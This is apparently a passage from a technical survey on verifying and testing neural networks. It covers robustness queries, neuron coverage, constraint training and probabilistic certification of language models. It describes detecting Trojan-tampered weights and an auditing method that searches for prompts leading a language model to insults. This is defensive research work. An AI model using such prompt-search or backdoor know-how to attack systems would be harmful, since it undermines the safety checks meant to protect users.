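A common objection to pixel-level queries is that they describe failures that rarely occur naturally. Fog, glare and unusual viewing angles usually change the pixels in a car camera's image by far more than the query's radius allows. Even moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a value at a sharp edge by almost the full brightness range. A network could therefore have no counterexamples within a radius of 8/255 and still fail in rain.

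One reply is that a proof covers every change within the radius, whatever its cause, including sensor noise and deliberate attacks. That makes the proofs valuable, but it doesn't make a typical counterexample realistic. If nobody is attacking the system, a counterexample that needs thousands of coordinated pixel changes may never occur.

Another reply is to vary something more meaningful than pixels. In the Dist Shift benchmark, a generator slants a handwritten digit, and the query covers a range of slants around an average one. The queries for the aircraft-part networks from Collins change 2 to 16 sensor readings by 5% to 40%. Such changes are easier to interpret but can still be unrealistic. For example, the changes to electricity demand in the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf don't exactly match physical laws, according to the benchmark's proposal.

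Translating a realistic change into a query can also add unrealistic inputs. The MetaRoom benchmark considers a camera that moves along one line or turns around one axis. Its queries let each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest it reaches during the movement, independently of the other pixels. The allowed images form a box with 5,376 dimensions, and the real images form a curve inside it. A proof for the box covers every real image, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position could produce.

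*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) expresses specifications in terms of concepts such as "wheels" or "ears". A vision-language model such as CLIP represents images and phrases as vectors, and the vector for an image that shows wheels should point in nearly the same direction as the vector for the phrase "wheels". The researchers learn a linear map from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's. They can then specify that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the image matches "wheels" better than "ears".

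This condition is simple enough for a verifier to check. If z is the image's representation and w and e are the two phrases' representations scaled to length 1, the condition is z·w > z·e, a comparison of two weighted sums. However, the proof is only as reliable as CLIP's representation of wheels and the map between the two models. It also covers a region of internal representations, some of which may not correspond to any image.

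### Queries that exercise parts of a network

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a similar measure for networks, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In the small network, with a threshold of 0, the reference input (0.6, 0.2) activates h1 but not h2, so its coverage is 50%.

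DeepXplore uses gradients to look for inputs that make several networks for the same task disagree and also activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The DL2 query for two digit classifiers also looks for inputs on which networks disagree, and Fischer and colleagues cite DeepXplore as earlier work on such inputs.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) write coverage requirements as logical formulas in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. The method is called "concolic" because it alternates between running the network on a concrete input and solving a symbolic formula. It looks for the existing test that comes closest to meeting a requirement, then solves for a nearby input that meets it.

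Suppose h2 must be positive in the small network. At (0.6, 0.2), the first ReLU is on and the input to the second is −0.2. Keeping the first ReLU on leaves only linear conditions, so a linear program can find the smallest change that makes x1 + x2 exceed 1. Both inputs have to rise by just over 0.1, for example to (0.71, 0.31). Together, the two tests now have 100% coverage.

The network labels both inputs A, so they achieve full coverage without exposing any of the counterexamples at (0.8, 0.6) and elsewhere. Stricter criteria can require particular combinations of neurons, but the label can still be A or B when both ReLUs are on.

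Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem on trained networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* The tests they generated to increase neuron coverage revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to favour certain labels. Coverage queries can still suggest varied inputs, but high coverage is weak evidence that a network is reliable.

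### Inputs that reveal tampering

A developer who runs a network on someone else's servers can't inspect its weights there, but can test for tampering by sending an input and comparing the output with the original network's. In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) use a logic solver to find inputs for which changing the weights visibly changes the output.

Suppose an attacker raises the weight from h2 to score B in the small network from 1 to 1.5. The reference input can't reveal this change because h2 is 0 there. A useful test input might be one where the change shifts score B by at least 0.1 but the label stays A, so that the input looks ordinary. The first condition requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2. The input (0.8, 0.4) meets both conditions, since the change raises score B from 0.2 to 0.3 and score A stays at 0.4.

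Ideally, one input would reveal every possible change to the weights, but finding it would require a query of the nested form "there exists an input such that for all tampered networks". On the small network, no such input exists. If an attacker raises the weight from x1 to h2 by 0.1 and lowers the weight from x2 to h2 by 0.2, the two changes cancel at (0.8, 0.4). Similar pairs of changes cancel at other inputs.

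Docena and colleagues consider Trojan attacks, in which a hidden pattern triggers a chosen label. They assume a typical attack, where the attacker increases the largest 30% of the weights into the output and leaves the rest unchanged or reduces them. Their query starts from a training or test image, and the solver Z3 looks for an altered version on which the outputs of the original network and the assumed tampered network differ by a required amount.

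They tried this on a small network that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs in 14×14 greyscale images. In about a minute, Z3 found an image for which a simulated attack moved the predicted probability by 7.44 percentage points, above the 1-point threshold they had set for the alarm. Storing the original weights with a different precision moved the probability by less than a thousandth of a point, so rounding alone would not have set off the alarm.

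Plain Z3 solved the formulas for only two of six networks. Docena and colleagues then recorded how often each ReLU was on for the training data, fixed every ReLU in its usual state, and tried to solve the simpler formula. If that failed, they freed the least predictable ReLU and tried again. This worked for five networks, but the solver ran out of resources on the largest, which had hidden layers of 90, 60 and 30 neurons. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the weights are intact, since the attack may be of another kind.

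### Retraining on counterexamples

Counterexamples can also help repair a network. A simple way is to find an input that violates the property, adjust the weights to remove the violation, and search again. For the small network at ε = 0.4, suppose training can change only the constant in h2, which starts at −1. The loss is the amount by which B leads, and each training step lowers the constant by 0.1.

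| Round | Constant in h2 | Counterexample | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | (0.9, 0.55) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −1.1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −1.2 | none exists | | |

The first step repairs (0.9, 0.55) but leaves (0.8, 0.6) wrong, so one counterexample wasn't enough. After the second step, score B exceeds score A by at most 2·x2 − 1.2, which is never positive in the region because x2 is at most 0.6 there. The repair also affects inputs outside the region. At (0.5, 0.65), score B falls from 0.15 to 0 and ties with score A. If that input belongs to class B, the network may now misclassify it.

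Fischer and colleagues train networks with DL2 in a similar way. For each batch of training images, projected gradient descent looks for inputs that violate the constraint. The training step then lowers the constraint's loss at those inputs, together with the ordinary loss for wrong labels. DL2 has no verifier, so this method has no equivalent of the proof in round 3.

Some constraints supply information that the labels don't. In one experiment, only 20% of a set of CIFAR-100 images had labels. The constraint required each group of related classes, such as people or trees, to have a total probability near 0 or near 1. Applying this constraint to the unlabelled images raised accuracy from 45.20% to 47.40%. In another experiment, a network learned to calculate the shortest distances in a graph from logical rules alone. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained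 on the correct distances.

The table shows the main results for constraints on inputs outside the training set. Constraint accuracy is the share of tests in which the network meets the constraint.

| Constraint | Dataset | Prediction accuracy without and with DL2 | Constraint accuracy without and with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 99.56%, 99.60% | 0%, 99.96% |
| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56%, 92.93% | 0%, 99.91% |
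| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.18%, 92.18% | 0%, 99.95% |
| Lipschitz | MNIST | 99.62%, 99.56% | 0%, 100% |
| Lipschitz | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79%, 81.10% | 0%, 98.64% |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 92.11%, 92.05% | 0%, 99.55% |
| Outputs on a line between two images | MNIST | 98.27%, 97.60% | 17.58%, 42.19% |

The Lipschitz constraint lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST but hardly at all on the other two datasets. The strictness of the limit alone doesn't explain this difference, because the limit for MNIST was three times as strict. Training also took longer. With the robustness constraint, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took about 419 seconds instead of 41.

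The CIFAR-10 robustness result looks almost too good, because the radius was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 brightness levels, while the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 73.71% robust accuracy at a radius of only 8 levels. The constraint can't require the label to stay correct, since the network mislabels 7.82% of the original test images but fails the constraint on only 0.05%. At least 7.77% of the images therefore meet the constraint despite being mislabeled.

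The constraint only requires the right class to reach a threshold, so other classes may still score higher. On the small network, for example, the requirement "score A is at least 0.1" holds at (0.8, 0.6), where the label is B. Fischer and colleagues write the constraint as a log-probability above a threshold and list a threshold of 0.52, but a log-probability can't exceed 0. They presumably used the raw score, which appears in another version of the formula in their paper.

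They don't explain how they measured constraint accuracy on test images. They probably used the same kind of gradient search as in training. If so, the figures count images for which the search found no violation, though some may still have one.

### Checking the training with a verifier

Flinkow and colleagues measured this gap in their comparison of differentiable logics. They trained small MNIST classifiers to keep the raw score of the right class at 3 or more within a radius of 0.4. For the network trained with DL2, an attack found no violation on any test image. They then ran the verifier Marabou on 500 randomly chosen test images, with a limit of 30 seconds for each.

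| Radius | DL2: proved | DL2: violated | DL2: undecided | Ordinary training: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 195 |
| 0.2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 0 |

At the radius used in training, more than half of the images had a violation that the attack had missed. Flinkow and colleagues report a success rate of 20.51%, or 73 of the 356 decided images. Including the undecided images, the true rate is between 14.6% and 43.4%.

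At a radius of 0.2, training with the constraint still raised the number of proofs from 3 to 384, while prediction accuracy fell from 96.50% to 93.07%. A developer who wants a guarantee at one radius could therefore train at a larger one and then run a verifier. But this constraint has the same weakness as DL2's. All ten scores can exceed 3 at once, so a proof doesn't guarantee the right label. Checking that the right class scores higher than each of the others would have required more queries per image.

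### Constraints that a network meets the easy way

Many useful constraints have the form "if P, then Q". They are true whenever P is false, so training can satisfy them without teaching the network anything about Q. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all training images of a 6 and added the rule that if the network labels an image a 9 when it is rotated 180 degrees, it should label the original a 6.

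The rule should teach the network to recognise a 6. But with existing methods such as DL2, the network tended to stop labelling the turned images as 9. This made P false and satisfied the rule for every image, including the real sixes.

Part of the problem is that "if P, then Q" means "not P or Q", and DL2's loss for "or" reaches zero as soon as either part is true. Li and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the two losses and learn the weights during training. The weights indicate which part should become true for a given image. For the sixes, they gradually shifted towards Q. The network reached an accuracy of 98.8%, comparable to that of a network trained with all the labels.

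Flinkow and colleagues found similar shortcuts in CIFAR-10 classifiers. One rule required "dog" to be at least as likely as "frog" whenever "cat" had a probability of at least 10%, and every other class had a similar rule. After training with Łukasiewicz logic, an attack found no violation for 97.07% of the test images, but prediction accuracy was only 18.66%, compared with 62.83% for ordinary training. The network had learned to give the right class a low probability, which kept the rules from applying. Training with DL2 gave an accuracy of 65.54%, but the rules held under attack for only 61.69% of images.

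A shortcut can also leave prediction accuracy almost unchanged. In an MNIST experiment, one rule required that if the even digits have a total probability of at least 60%, the even digits other than the right answer are together at least three times as likely as all the odd digits. A second rule swapped "even" and "odd". With four of the logics, one rule's condition was true for every image and the other's for none.

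For example, a network could give a picture of a 3 a probability of 20% for "3" and 16% for each of the five even digits. It labels the picture correctly because 3 is the most likely digit. The first rule holds because the even digits total 80%, more than three times the 20% for the odd digits. The second rule doesn't apply because the odd digits total less than 60%. A developer would notice this only by counting how often each condition is true, so any report of constraint accuracy should include those counts.

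### From sentences to boxes

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. Replacing one letter can turn "now" into "not", while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. The safeNLP benchmark therefore uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. A small classifier with 128 hidden neurons then sorts the embeddings into two classes.

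The benchmark has two classifiers. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other concerns medical questions. Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Tanvi Dinkar, who proposed the benchmark, suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems.

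To build a query, they change letters and words in a sentence and have a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. They then embed all the versions and draw the smallest box that contains them. The property holds if the classifier gives every point in the box the right class. The winner of the 2026 competition settled every one of these queries, and 61.3% of the boxes violate the property.

This differs from the rate at which the classifier misclassifies what people write. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three versions of a sentence landed at (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6). The smallest box containing all three would include (0.2, 0.6), which may be far from the embedding of any real sentence, so a counterexample there might never occur in use. The box could also contain a sentence with a different meaning, which the classifier would be right to put in the other class.

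A proof covers only the points inside the box, and a new rewording may land outside it. Enlarging the box would cover more rewordings, but also more points that mean something else or nothing. The proof also doesn't show that the language model producing the embeddings places similar sentences close together, because that model isn't part of the verified network.

### Searching for prompts

A query can be used to find a prompt that leads a language model to a certain output. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) search for such prompts in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. An auditor might look for a harmless-looking prompt that the model continues with an insult, or a French prompt that it continues in English.

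The search has to choose whole tokens, which are words or parts of words, so it can't adjust a prompt gradually, as it could a pixel's value. There are also too many combinations to try. GPT-2, one of the models they audited, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion three-token prompts. Their method changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how well each possible replacement would work, then calculates exactly how well the most promising ones work.

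The method searches for counterexamples, so its result is conclusive only when it finds one. Even then, the prompt may be an odd string that no user would type, unless the auditor adds a condition requiring it to read like natural text.

### What is provable about language models

Exact proofs are still limited to much smaller models. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition use the same basic design as large language models but have only two or three layers. Their designers also replaced one standard component to make verification easier, and the radius was a single brightness level. The winner still left more than a third of the queries on these models unanswered.

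For large language models, recent work mostly proves statements about probabilities. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025) defines a distribution of prompts that mention different demographic groups, samples from it, and calculates limits on how often the model gives a biased response. For example, if a model failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an auditor who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

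Such a certificate treats the model as a black box, so it works for models of any size. But it applies only to the chosen distribution, and an attacker can pick prompts that the distribution almost never produces.

*BEAVER* (2025) calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's output for one prompt meets a condition. The limits don't depend on sampling, because the method explores possible continuations token by token. Suppose the complete answers found so far that meet the condition have a total probability of 70%, and beginnings that already break it have 20%. The model then meets the condition with a probability between 70% and 80%, and exploring more continuations narrows the range. The limits are calculated the same way as for an input region divided into safe, unsafe and undecided pieces, but they apply only to that one prompt.
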